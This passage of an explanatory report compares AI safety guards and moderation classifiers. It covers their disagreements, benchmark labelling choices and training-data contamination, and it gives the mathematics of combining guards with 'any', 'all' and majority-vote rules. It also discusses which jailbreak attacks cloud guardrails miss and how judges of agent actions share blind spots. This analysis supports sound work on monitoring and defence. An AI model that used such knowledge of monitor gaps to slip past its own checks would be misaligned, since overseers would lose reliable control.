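| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

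(Azure Content Moderator is a different product from Azure AI Content Safety. OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a slip, because the accuracy of 70.3% in the same row of the paper implies a miss rate of about 54%.)

The paper does not count how often two services disagreed, but the error rates set a minimum. On Civil Comments, Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and Perspective API flagged 3.3%, so they disagreed on at least 55.1% of those. On the hateful half, the gap between their miss rates gives at least 19.1%. Together:

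(55.1% + 19.1%) / 2 = 37.1%

A site that switched between these two services would have changed its decision on at least 18,500 of the 50,000 comments.

OpenAI's service and Azure's had similar error rates, which are compatible with disagreement on anywhere from 3% to 46% of the comments.

Performance also varied by target. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The researchers replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones to separate the effect of the group's name from that of the rest of the sentence. Every service gave higher scores, on average, to sentences that named LGBTQIA+ people. Amazon's service had the largest bias against Muslim and Jewish people on harmless sentences, although it was among the most accurate overall. OpenAI's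 showed the least bias across groups.

All of the services also missed more when the hate was implied. Perspective API missed 21% of the hateful comments in Civil Comments and 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. This is partly due to its threshold. Perspective ranked ToxiGen's statements by risk better than Amazon's service did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 against 0.79 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance), but it still missed far more of the hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of them and brought its verdicts closer to Amazon's.

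A hosted service can also label the same inputs differently after it is retrained. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without announcing it. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking. For an application that used Perspective throughout, the effect would have been similar to swapping guards, even though its code stayed the same.

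### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guards of three large cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. Its researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, so different settings can't easily explain disagreement between the guards. They used the same main model on all three platforms and finished the test before 10 March 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the platforms' own guards fall short.

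The test had 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. The malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks on language models, and all of them had already worked against some model. These are the numbers that each platform blocked before the main model saw them:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
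| Malicious prompts blocked, of 123 | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 1 blocked one harmless prompt and Platform 3 blocked 131. Palo Alto Networks mentions that the other two platforms allowed the prompt Platform 1 blocked, so Platforms 1 and 3 disagreed on 132 harmless prompts. They agreed on 87% of the harmless prompts, but their kappa was about zero because they never blocked the same one.

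For the malicious prompts, the least possible disagreement is 114 − 65 = 49. The most is 67, which would happen if Platform 1 had caught all nine of the prompts that Platform 3 missed. (Elsewhere the article gives Platform 1 only 51 misses, where the table implies 58. With 51 misses, the minimum would be 42.)

Platforms 2 and 3 blocked similar numbers of attacks but disagreed on many harmless prompts. They blocked 112 and 114 attacks, respectively, and can't have disagreed on more than 20. They disagreed on at least 125 harmless prompts. Platform 2 blocked only six, all of them requests to review code. Platform 3 blocked 131, including 95 mathematics questions and 25 requests to review code. A tutoring company that moved from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would gain almost no extra protection against these attacks and might start turning away students who asked for help with algebra.

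Many of the disagreements about malicious prompts may not have affected what users received. When the researchers switched off the input guards, the main model still refused 109 of the 123 prompts. The input guards would matter more in front of a model that refused less often.

### What raises and lowers disagreement

Several studies ran WildGuard alongside another classifier, which gives some idea of how much the choice of texts affects agreement. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares it with Llama Guard 3 on answers to AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. *MUSE* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.2, used to judge whether a model had complied with a harmful request.

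| Guards compared | Texts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 | 200 answers to AdvBench | 93% | 0.84 |
| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 | 6,920 answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* | About 90% | 0.66 |
| WildGuard and GPT-5.2 | 1,175 single exchanges | 98.3% | 0.65 |
| WildGuard and GPT-5.2 | 290 turns from longer conversations | 62.1% | 0.28 |

Guards seem to agree more often when answers are clear-cut. The AdvBench comparison used 200 selected answers, of which WildGuard had labelled 135 as refusals and 65 as compliance. Llama Guard's safe and unsafe verdicts matched those labels in 186 cases. Many answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, such as a warning that intercepting network traffic is illegal followed by advice on preventing it, and this gives guards more room to differ.

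Partial compliance caused much of the disagreement in *MUSE*. The figures in the table count an answer as harmful only if GPT-5.2 judged that the model had fully complied. When partial compliance also counted, agreement on the longer conversations rose from 62.1% to 77.9% and kappa from 0.28 to 0.53, but kappa on the single exchanges fell from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers chose the 290 turns to cover all of the study's attack goals, and they describe the two classifiers as seeing the same input only in the single exchanges. The drop from 98% to 62% therefore can't be attributed to conversation length alone.

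Guards can also apply different tests of harm to the same answer. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with a general-purpose Qwen model on 5,040 answers. The Qwen model flagged general explanations of lock-picking, which Llama Guard passed because they weren't direct instructions for an attack. That disagreement is a difference of policy. Llama Guard also made mistakes, flagging some refusals, such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable", because they named a harmful subject.

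Agreement is even harder when the meaning of language depends on the speaker. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guards and general-purpose models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. About 59% of the posts used the word in its reclaimed sense, to express pride or solidarity. The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30.

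WildGuard flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed way. Its developers designed it for conversations with AI systems, but the result still shows what could happen if a social platform installed it. ShieldGemma did better, and its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed slurs. The added line also lowered its scores for derogatory posts, so the guard became more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. Chance and Chang argue that what happens to a reclaimed post depends less on a platform's stated policy than on whose moderation system it has installed.

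Training data can produce large disagreements even between classifiers with the same design. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, before most of today's guard models existed. They trained eight copies of the language model BERT, each on a different collection of offensive speech, and added a ninth, publicly available classifier. They ran all nine on three million YouTube comments about news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

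Fleiss' kappa for all nine classifiers was 0.27 on the CNN comments, 0.25 on Fox's and 0.22 on MSNBC's. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine. Another 17.5% were flagged by exactly one, so a site would remove each of those comments only if it used that classifier. The classifiers split almost evenly on a further 10.1%, with four or five flagging each comment.

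On a smaller set of comments, people agreed with each other slightly more than the classifiers did. The highest agreement between annotators of different political leanings was a kappa of 0.43, between Democrats and independents. Every pair of political groups agreed with each other more than any group agreed with a classifier.

A shared written policy can make capable models agree more often. In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label when both read the platform's rules. Some of their remaining disagreements were about which kind of unsafe content a post contained. Qwen often labelled adult posts "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual" or "figurative". This difference matters if an application hides some adult content behind a warning and removes the rest, but not if it blocks all three labels.

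## Can a benchmark say which guard is right?

A benchmark settles disagreements between guards with labels. Human labellers mark each text as safe or unsafe, and a guard loses a point whenever its verdict differs from the label. The labels follow some policy, even if nobody has written it down. A guard that applies a different policy perfectly will still lose points, so a ranking partly measures how closely each guard's policy matches the labellers' policy.

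### One threshold and four winners

Harsh and colleagues ranked their 14 open guards by recall. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 83.97%, followed by NVIDIA's Nemotron guard with 77% and WildGuard with 74%. The largest guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, had a recall of only 25%.

About 85% of the labels came from another guard, Perspective API, because every prompt from RealToxicityPrompts was labeled by applying a 0.5 threshold to its Perspective score. So on most of the test, a guard earned points by agreeing with Perspective. That score was also an average for the prompt and the text that originally followed it, but the guards were given only the prompt, so some of their apparent errors may come from the missing text.

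The researchers repeated the scoring with other thresholds, which changed the labels but not the texts or the guards' verdicts. The table gives F1 for the four guards that ranked first at one or more thresholds, and for a hypothetical program that flags everything.

| Perspective score that counts as harmful | Above 0.3 | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts labelled harmful | 91% | 79% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
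| Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.756 | 0.582 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.605 | 0.525 |
| DynaGuard | 0.672 | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.553 |
| Flag everything | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.707 | 0.485 | 0.392 |

Qwen3Guard falls from first place to tenth as the threshold rises. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true of the top places on recall. Qwen3Guard has the highest recall at every threshold, but it flags two-thirds of all prompts, more than any other guard tested.

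Whether Qwen3Guard leads on recall or on precision depends on how the researchers count its "controversial" label. When they counted it as safe instead of unsafe, recall fell to 47%, which would put Qwen3Guard tenth, but precision rose to 89%, the highest of any guard in the test, and the false-alarm rate fell from 46% to about 7%.

### How much does the test reward flagging?

A program that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 100% and top the ranking. Even on F1, it would beat eight of the 14 guards at the standard threshold and all of them at the two lowest thresholds, because more than half of the test prompts are harmful. All the harmless prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, so a guard could raise a false alarm only on that dataset.

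Recall alone can be misleading. The researchers included PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier from Intel, and counted its "impolite" label as unsafe. It came ninth with a recall of 59%, well above Llama Guard's 33%. But Llama Guard flagged 11% of the harmless prompts, while PoliteGuard's precision implies that it flagged about 54%, so PoliteGuard barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

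The paper also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts and labels go together and is close to 0 for a guard that flags at random. Nemotron leads on this measure with 0.46, Qwen3Guard is fifth with 0.40, and PoliteGuard is last with 0.05. (A chart in the paper shows more false alarms than its tables do for every guard except Qwen3Guard, and would put Qwen3Guard first on F1. The tables are consistent with one another, so they are probably the better guide.)

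Harsh and colleagues put recall first because they consider a miss riskier than a false alarm. Whether that favours Qwen3Guard depends on the traffic as well as on the costs. If *p* is the share of inputs that are harmful, the average cost of a guard's errors is

*p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Qwen3Guard's miss rate is 51 percentage points lower than Llama Guard's, but its false-alarm rate is 35 points higher. With the test's mix of prompts, Qwen3Guard is the better choice if a miss is at least 0.57 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of inputs are harmful and the error rates stay the same, a miss has to be about 34 times as bad for Qwen3Guard to be the better choice.

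Overall recall also hides a weakness in Qwen3Guard that would matter to a chatbot operator. StrongREJECT contains direct requests for forbidden help, the kind a malicious user might send a chatbot. Nemotron, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian caught all 154 requests in the test, while Qwen3Guard missed 70. These requests make up less than 0.4% of the harmful prompts, so the misses barely affected Qwen3Guard's overall recall.

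### Choosing the datasets and writing the policies

Artificial Analysis used a suite with much more harmless text. Its comparison covers 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline score is the unweighted average of a guard's F1 on the three datasets, so each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. This stops ToxicChat from dominating the score, but a few mistakes on XSTest's hand-written prompts can outweigh many on ToxicChat's real traffic.

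NVIDIA was a partner in Artificial Analysis's comparison of 15 models and makes four of them. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published its prompts, which makes the work easier to check. It concluded that no single guard is best for every product.

The published prompts show that the guards weren't all following the same rules. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their own taxonomies. Artificial Analysis wrote policies for the guards that need one, and these differ:

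| Guard | Sexual content in the policy | Attempts to jailbreak the main model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Forbids content that involves minors or is non-consensual or exploitative | Not mentioned |
| Granite Guardian | Forbids sexual exploitation | Forbidden |
| ShieldGemma | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content. The guard would lose points for following this policy on a test set with stricter labels, so its F1 depends partly on how well Artificial Analysis guessed the labellers' rules. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a guard that can also take an operator's policy, but Artificial Analysis ran it without one.

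The latency figures need similar care. Artificial Analysis timed 450 prompts per guard, one at a time. It ran the downloadable models on its own high-end graphics processors and timed them on the same machine, but it timed OpenAI's service through OpenAI's public endpoint, so that figure includes network time. The order might change on slower hardware, and single requests don't show how a guard performs under heavy traffic.

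Two benchmarks can put different guards first and both be correct, because they use different datasets. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that four versions of IBM's Granite Guardian scored 85% or 86% across the 40 datasets of GuardBench, while guards from NVIDIA and Meta scored 76% to 82%. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, a version of Granite Guardian came fifth on recall, behind NVIDIA's guard.

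### Different winners in different fields

A guard's average score on general-purpose datasets is weak evidence of how well it will work in a specialised product. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains, including finance, law and education. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

The team began with more than 150 published policies, such as platform rules, bar association guidance and the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them. Language models with weak safety training wrote texts that broke a given rule, and the team also had texts written on the same topic that complied with it. This ties each label to a rule that readers can look up. But the label depends on what the generating model was asked to write, so a model that misunderstood the rule could produce a wrongly labelled text.

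These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | Messaging on social media | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
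| OpenAI Moderation (newer version) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The best-performing guard differs by field. Llama Guard 3 nearly matches the best guards on cybersecurity but fails almost completely on code generation.

Azure's recall was 0% in finance, 0.3% in law and 0.1% in code generation. This is expected, since a request for help with money laundering, for example, falls outside all four of Azure's categories. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on Azure to detect fraud, but these results don't measure how well Azure detects hate. Its 13% recall on social media messages is harder to interpret, because platform rules cover some abuse that falls within Azure's categories and much that doesn't.

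The matching harmless texts also expose guards that flag too freely. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall in law, 87%, but its F1 of 0.62 implies a precision of only 49%. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the guard flagged about 92% of the harmless ones, which means it was reacting to the subject rather than the violation.

Even an upgrade within one model family can change recall a lot. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, recall on social media messages rose from 36% to 55%, while recall on violations of the EU's data protection law fell from 60% to 3%. A company that used the older version to catch privacy problems could lose nearly all of that protection by upgrading.

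### Training on the benchmark's own data

A guard has an advantage on a benchmark if it was trained on data from the same source. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) combined 13 existing datasets into a collection of about 166,000 prompts, some with responses. They trained their own guard, GGuard, on this collection, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model, and released a separate test set of nearly 6,700 items.

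GGuard achieved a macro F1 of 0.83 on the test prompts, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI Moderation and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe texts. ShieldGemma scored 0.71, so GGuard's lead over the best outside guard was smaller than the abstract suggests. The researchers left ShieldGemma out of later comparisons because they found its scores inconsistent when it applied several rules at once.

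Training on the same collection can raise a guard's score in two ways. If a test item also appears in the training data, the guard may have memorized its label. Even without shared items, the guard learns how each dataset's annotators treated borderline cases. OpenAI's service hadn't been trained to follow those conventions, so part of the gap reflects familiarity with the labels.

Machlovi and colleagues also tested three of the guards on five other datasets:

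| Dataset | GGuard | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardEval prompts | 0.832 | 0.641 | 0.614 |
| XSTest | 0.864 | 0.558 | 0.904 |
| PolygloToxicity | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| OLID | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| TweetEval | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| HateCheck | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average of the five outside datasets | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

GGuard's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08, and it comes first on only two of the five tests. It still has the best average, so some of what it learned in training probably carries over to new data. But this evidence isn't fully independent, because GGuard's training data includes 20,000 items from MetaHate, a collection that merges more than 60 hate speech datasets and could share posts with some of these tests.

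The team's experiments with other models suggest that the data mattered a lot. They trained general-purpose models from Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and Google on GuardEval and tested them on prompts from NVIDIA's safety dataset, one of GuardEval's 13 sources. The four scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 before training and from 0.80 to 0.82 afterwards. On ToxicChat, another source, Alibaba's model rose from 0.18 to 0.82. It had scored at least 0.74 on two of the other datasets before training, so the training can't have taught it to recognize harm from scratch. Much of the gain probably came from learning ToxicChat's conventions or the required output format.

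WildGuard's score of 0.28 on GuardEval looks suspicious, because it scored between 0.69 and 0.89 on four of the datasets used to build GuardEval. A program that always returned "safe" would have a macro F1 of 0.33 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The low score seems at least as likely to come from a fault in reading WildGuard's output as from WildGuard misclassifying so many prompts.

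### What a buyer sees in any-guardrail

Developers who use any-guardrail can compare guards using the benchmark table on each guard's documentation page. The table here combines those from the *WildGuard*, *Llama Guard* and *Nemotron Content Safety* pages. An asterisk marks results that carry Mozilla.ai's contamination warning, meaning the guard was trained on that dataset.

| Test | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Nemotron (4 billion parameters) |
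|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, F1 | 0.816 | 0.841 | 0.824 |
| WildGuardMix, F1 | 0.956* | 0.830 | 0.888 |
| Aegis, F1 | 0.861 | 0.765 | 0.853* |
| JailbreakBench, F1 | 0.811 | 0.891 | 0.834 |
| XSTest, false-alarm rate | 1.2% | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| OR-Bench, false-alarm rate | 78.9% | 12.6% | 67.4% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard each come first in three rows. One of WildGuard's wins is on the collection its training data came from. The comparison by Artificial Analysis has the same problem, because WildGuardTest comes from that collection and makes up a third of WildGuard's average score there.

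The warnings help a buyer, and so does the use of one testing program for all three guards. But *Benchmarks & Model Cards* requires comparable scores to share a dataset version, and these pages list the version as "unspecified" and omit the number of test items. The three OR-Bench rates are exact multiples of 1/95, so that test may have used as few as 95 harmless prompts.

The largest gap in the pages is that they don't show which items each guard got wrong. WildGuard's F1 on OpenAI's data is 0.816, and *poly guard* lists 0.817 for PolyGuard, a guard model unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark. A buyer can't tell from these scores whether the two guards make nearly the same decisions or differ on many texts.

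The false-alarm rates at least limit how much the two guards could have disagreed. If the OR-Bench test did use 95 prompts, WildGuard flagged 75 of them and Nemotron flagged 64, so they disagreed on at least 11 and at most 51. Mozilla.ai could replace that range with an exact number by publishing each guard's verdict on each prompt.

### Is a disputed verdict an error or a policy?

When a guard disagrees with a label, the guard may have made a mistake, or it may be applying a different rule. Sometimes the label itself is wrong. Machlovi and colleagues list items on which guards disagreed, and these four show how hard it can be to tell:

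| Prompt | Label | Guards that flagged it | Guards that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that uses a racial slur and asks whether its targets enjoy serving people | Unsafe | OpenAI | Llama Guard, NVIDIA, GGuard |
| A request for Jeff Bezos's home address | Safe | Llama Guard, NVIDIA, GGuard | OpenAI |
| A request for links to reinforce the idea that vaccines cause autism | Safe | Llama Guard, GGuard | NVIDIA, OpenAI |
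| A request for a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence in Paris | Unsafe | GGuard | Llama Guard, NVIDIA, OpenAI |

Llama Guard and NVIDIA's guard were wrong to pass the slur, because their written taxonomies both include hate. OpenAI's service has no category for privacy, so it followed its own policy when it passed the request for an address. Flagging that request was also reasonable for the other three guards, but the benchmark counts them as wrong, even though it lists the prompt under personal information.

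The last two labels are hard to defend together. Both prompts come from NVIDIA's dataset and carry the category "needs caution", yet the benchmark labels the request for vaccine misinformation safe and the request for a dictionary unsafe. Machlovi and colleagues kept the labels from the source datasets and didn't have people review them against one shared rule. A guard's score on items like these is very weak evidence of how well it judges prompts.

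A pattern across many items can be more informative than a single dispute. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profanity. A simple explanation is that Meta's taxonomy has no category for profanity, so Llama Guard was mostly following its policy when it passed those prompts. The researchers suggest instead that it relies on keywords rather than meaning, but that doesn't fit the results, since profanity is one of the easiest things to find with keywords.

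Llama Guard's 21% recall on threats is harder to interpret, because its category for violent crimes might cover only some threats. An experimenter could add an explicit rule against threats and run the same prompts again. A large rise in recall would suggest a difference in policy. If recall barely changed, the guard might be unable to detect threats, or it might not be applying the new rule, as seemed to happen with Llama Guard 4 and parts of Bluesky's policy. Repeated runs of the original prompts would also help rule out jitter.

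Some disputes remain after people have read the same rule. The two annotators in the Common Crawl study by Stranisci and colleagues, for example, often disagreed. Machlovi and colleagues propose measuring such splits with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of annotators who chose each label. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the annotators divide evenly between safe and unsafe. With three votes for unsafe and two for safe, it is 0.97. A benchmark that keeps only the majority label would still count a guard's answer of "safe" as wrong.

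## Does running several guards together improve safety?

An operator who can't tell which of two guards is right can run both on every input and combine their verdicts. Guards combined this way form an ensemble, which can catch harmful text more often than its members do or block harmless text less often, depending on the rule that combines the verdicts and how often the guards make the same mistakes.

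### What "any" and "all" do

The "any" rule blocks an input if at least one guard flags it, and the "all" rule blocks it only if every guard does. A majority vote blocks it if more than half of the guards flag it. A weighted rule multiplies each guard's score by a weight, adds the results and blocks the input if the total is above a threshold. The *ensemble guard* documentation page for OxideShield, a guard library, lists all four as options.

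If an application has two guards and reads only `valid`, weights add nothing, because every choice of weights amounts to "any", "all" or using only one guard. Weighting graded scores gives more options, but the guards' scores may not be comparable.

Take guards A and B from the earlier example, whose flags overlap much more in case 1 than in case 2.

| | One guard | "Any", case 1 | "Any", case 2 | "All", case 1 | "All", case 2 |
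|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% | 80% | 95% | 70% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.25% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

In case 2, the "any" rule raises recall to 95% because each guard misses 50 of the 200 harmful inputs but only 10 get past both. In case 1, 40 get past both, so recall reaches only 80%.

False alarms matter more in ordinary traffic because few inputs are harmful. Suppose a million inputs arrive and 1% of them are harmful. In case 2, one guard catches 7,500 of the 10,000 harmful inputs and raises 61,875 false alarms. Compared with one guard, the "any" rule catches 2,000 more harmful inputs but raises 49,500 more false alarms, about 25 for each extra catch. The "all" rule catches 2,000 fewer harmful inputs than one guard and raises 49,500 fewer false alarms.

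"Any" is the better rule here if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, and "all" is better below that. Using one guard alone is never better than both rules. An input that both guards flag counts once under "any" and once under "all", so the two rules together produce exactly as many catches and false alarms as the two guards do separately. On average, then, the rules' errors are as bad as the guards' errors, and at least one of the rules must do as well as a single guard.

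That argument leaves out the false alarms the second guard adds, and it keeps both thresholds fixed. The operator could also catch more harmful text by lowering guard A's threshold. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single guard set to the same false-alarm rate.

Under the "any" rule, adding guards can quickly increase false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) bounds the combined false-alarm rate between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. Five guards with rates of 6.25% each could have a combined rate anywhere from 6.25% to 31.25%. An operator can keep the combined rate at or below 5% by holding each of the five to 1%, but that means raising their thresholds, which lowers their recall.

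Adding up results from separate tests can also underestimate how often combined safeguards refuse harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied seven safeguards, only one of which was a guard model. Their separate results implied that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the main model's output, so later ones received different input than when tested alone.

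### Why shared misses limit the gain

Two guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ would both miss a share p₁ × p₂ of harmful inputs if their misses were unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate when they are related:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. Guards A and B each miss 25%, so both would miss the same 6.25% if ρ were 0. In case 1, both miss the same 20%, which makes ρ about 0.73. In case 2, both miss the same 5%, which makes ρ about −0.07. Case 2 is slightly better than independence, and an operator shouldn't expect to find such a pair often.

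Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these overlaps in systems that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The study compared language models acting as judges with a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. These are the miss rates on 560 actions that should have been blocked:

| Pair | Each alone | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
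|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Adding the second judge still halved the misses, but multiplying the two judges' miss rates would predict a much larger reduction. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, which is about 1.3 for the two judges in the table.

A component's own miss rate didn't reliably show how much it would add to the group. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, but it caught a few that three judges had missed.

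By analogy, a keyword filter might add more to Llama Guard than a second guard built on a similar language model. This is tentative because Yang tested agent actions rather than conversations, and nobody was adapting the actions to evade the checks. The rules and the judges also overlapped much more in what they missed on an outside set of actions, where every component missed most cases.

Guards can share misses even if their developers shared no data or methods, because some inputs are hard for all guards. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap in the judges' misses, depending on how the study measured difficulty and counted misses. Choosing guards from different vendors does not reduce that part of the overlap.

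### When does a majority vote beat its best member?

For three voters, Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives a formula for what a majority vote gains over its best member:

G = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the accuracy of the best member, and G is the accuracy of the vote minus B. D is the share of inputs that both voters in a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs. F is the share of inputs that all three voters get wrong.

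The formula follows from counting the inputs the vote gets wrong, which are those where at least two of the three voters are wrong. Adding up the share of inputs that both voters in each pair get wrong gives 3D. That sum counts an input once if exactly two voters are wrong and three times if all three are. Subtracting 2F removes the extra counts, so the vote's error rate is 3D − 2F.

Suppose three guards are each 90% accurate and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, each pair is wrong together on 1% of inputs and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so the vote is wrong on 2.8%, which is 7.2 percentage points better than a single guard. If each pair is wrong together on 5% of inputs and all three are wrong on 4%, the vote is wrong on 7%, which is only 3 points better.

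A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best guard alone. Suppose one guard is 95% accurate and the other two are 85% accurate. The best guard and each weaker guard are both wrong on 3% of inputs, the two weaker guards are both wrong on 8%, and all three are wrong on 2%. The vote is then wrong on 14% − 4% = 10% of inputs, twice the best guard's error rate, because the weaker guards often outvote it when it is right.

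Kim tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 general-purpose language models on three sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. The trio's majority vote beat its best member in 9.95% of trios on one set, 4.68% on another and 0.61% on the third. In every trio, at least one model correctly answered some question that the best model got wrong, but the vote usually missed these correct answers because two wrong models outvote one correct one.

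These trios included many that no sensible operator would choose, such as one strong model with two weak ones, so the low success rates don't apply to carefully selected guards. But an operator who selects guards that often disagree could end up with guards that are often wrong. One measure of diversity that Kim tested, the share of questions that two models don't both answer correctly, almost exactly tracked the models' average error rate.

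Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem if their errors are correlated. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the number of equally good voters grows without limit:

error limit = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *p* is each voter's accuracy. In this model a hidden score determines each vote. ρ is the correlation between the voters' hidden scores, so ρ isn't directly comparable with the correlation between misses above. If each voter is 80% accurate and ρ is 0.6, adding more voters lowers the error rate from 20% to a limit of about 14%. If the voters were independent, the limit would be zero.

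According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026), a cleverer rule can't get below that limit if the voters are equally accurate and equally correlated. The paper also proves that picking the most accurate models forms the best group when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model that makes different mistakes may add more.

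Ensembles might also give steadier verdicts when rewording a policy makes individual judges flip. Weng and colleagues found that, for every pair of judges, both flipped on less than 20% of the items where at least one did. Treating this as close to independence, as they do, is too generous, because two judges that each flipped independently on 10% of items would have an overlap of only about 5%. They left testing an ensemble for future work.

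### How many flags should it take?

An operator with five guards can block an input after one flag, five flags or any number in between. The best number depends on how bad it is to block a safe input compared with letting a harmful one through, so a majority vote isn't necessarily the right rule.

Li and Hai tested this with 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on every item, which gave 174,384 votes. The voters were general-purpose models, not guards, but the decision has the same form. The group accepts an item if enough voters approve it, and requiring unanimous approval lets any voter block it.

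They measured the loss from a rule as

loss = share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items accepted

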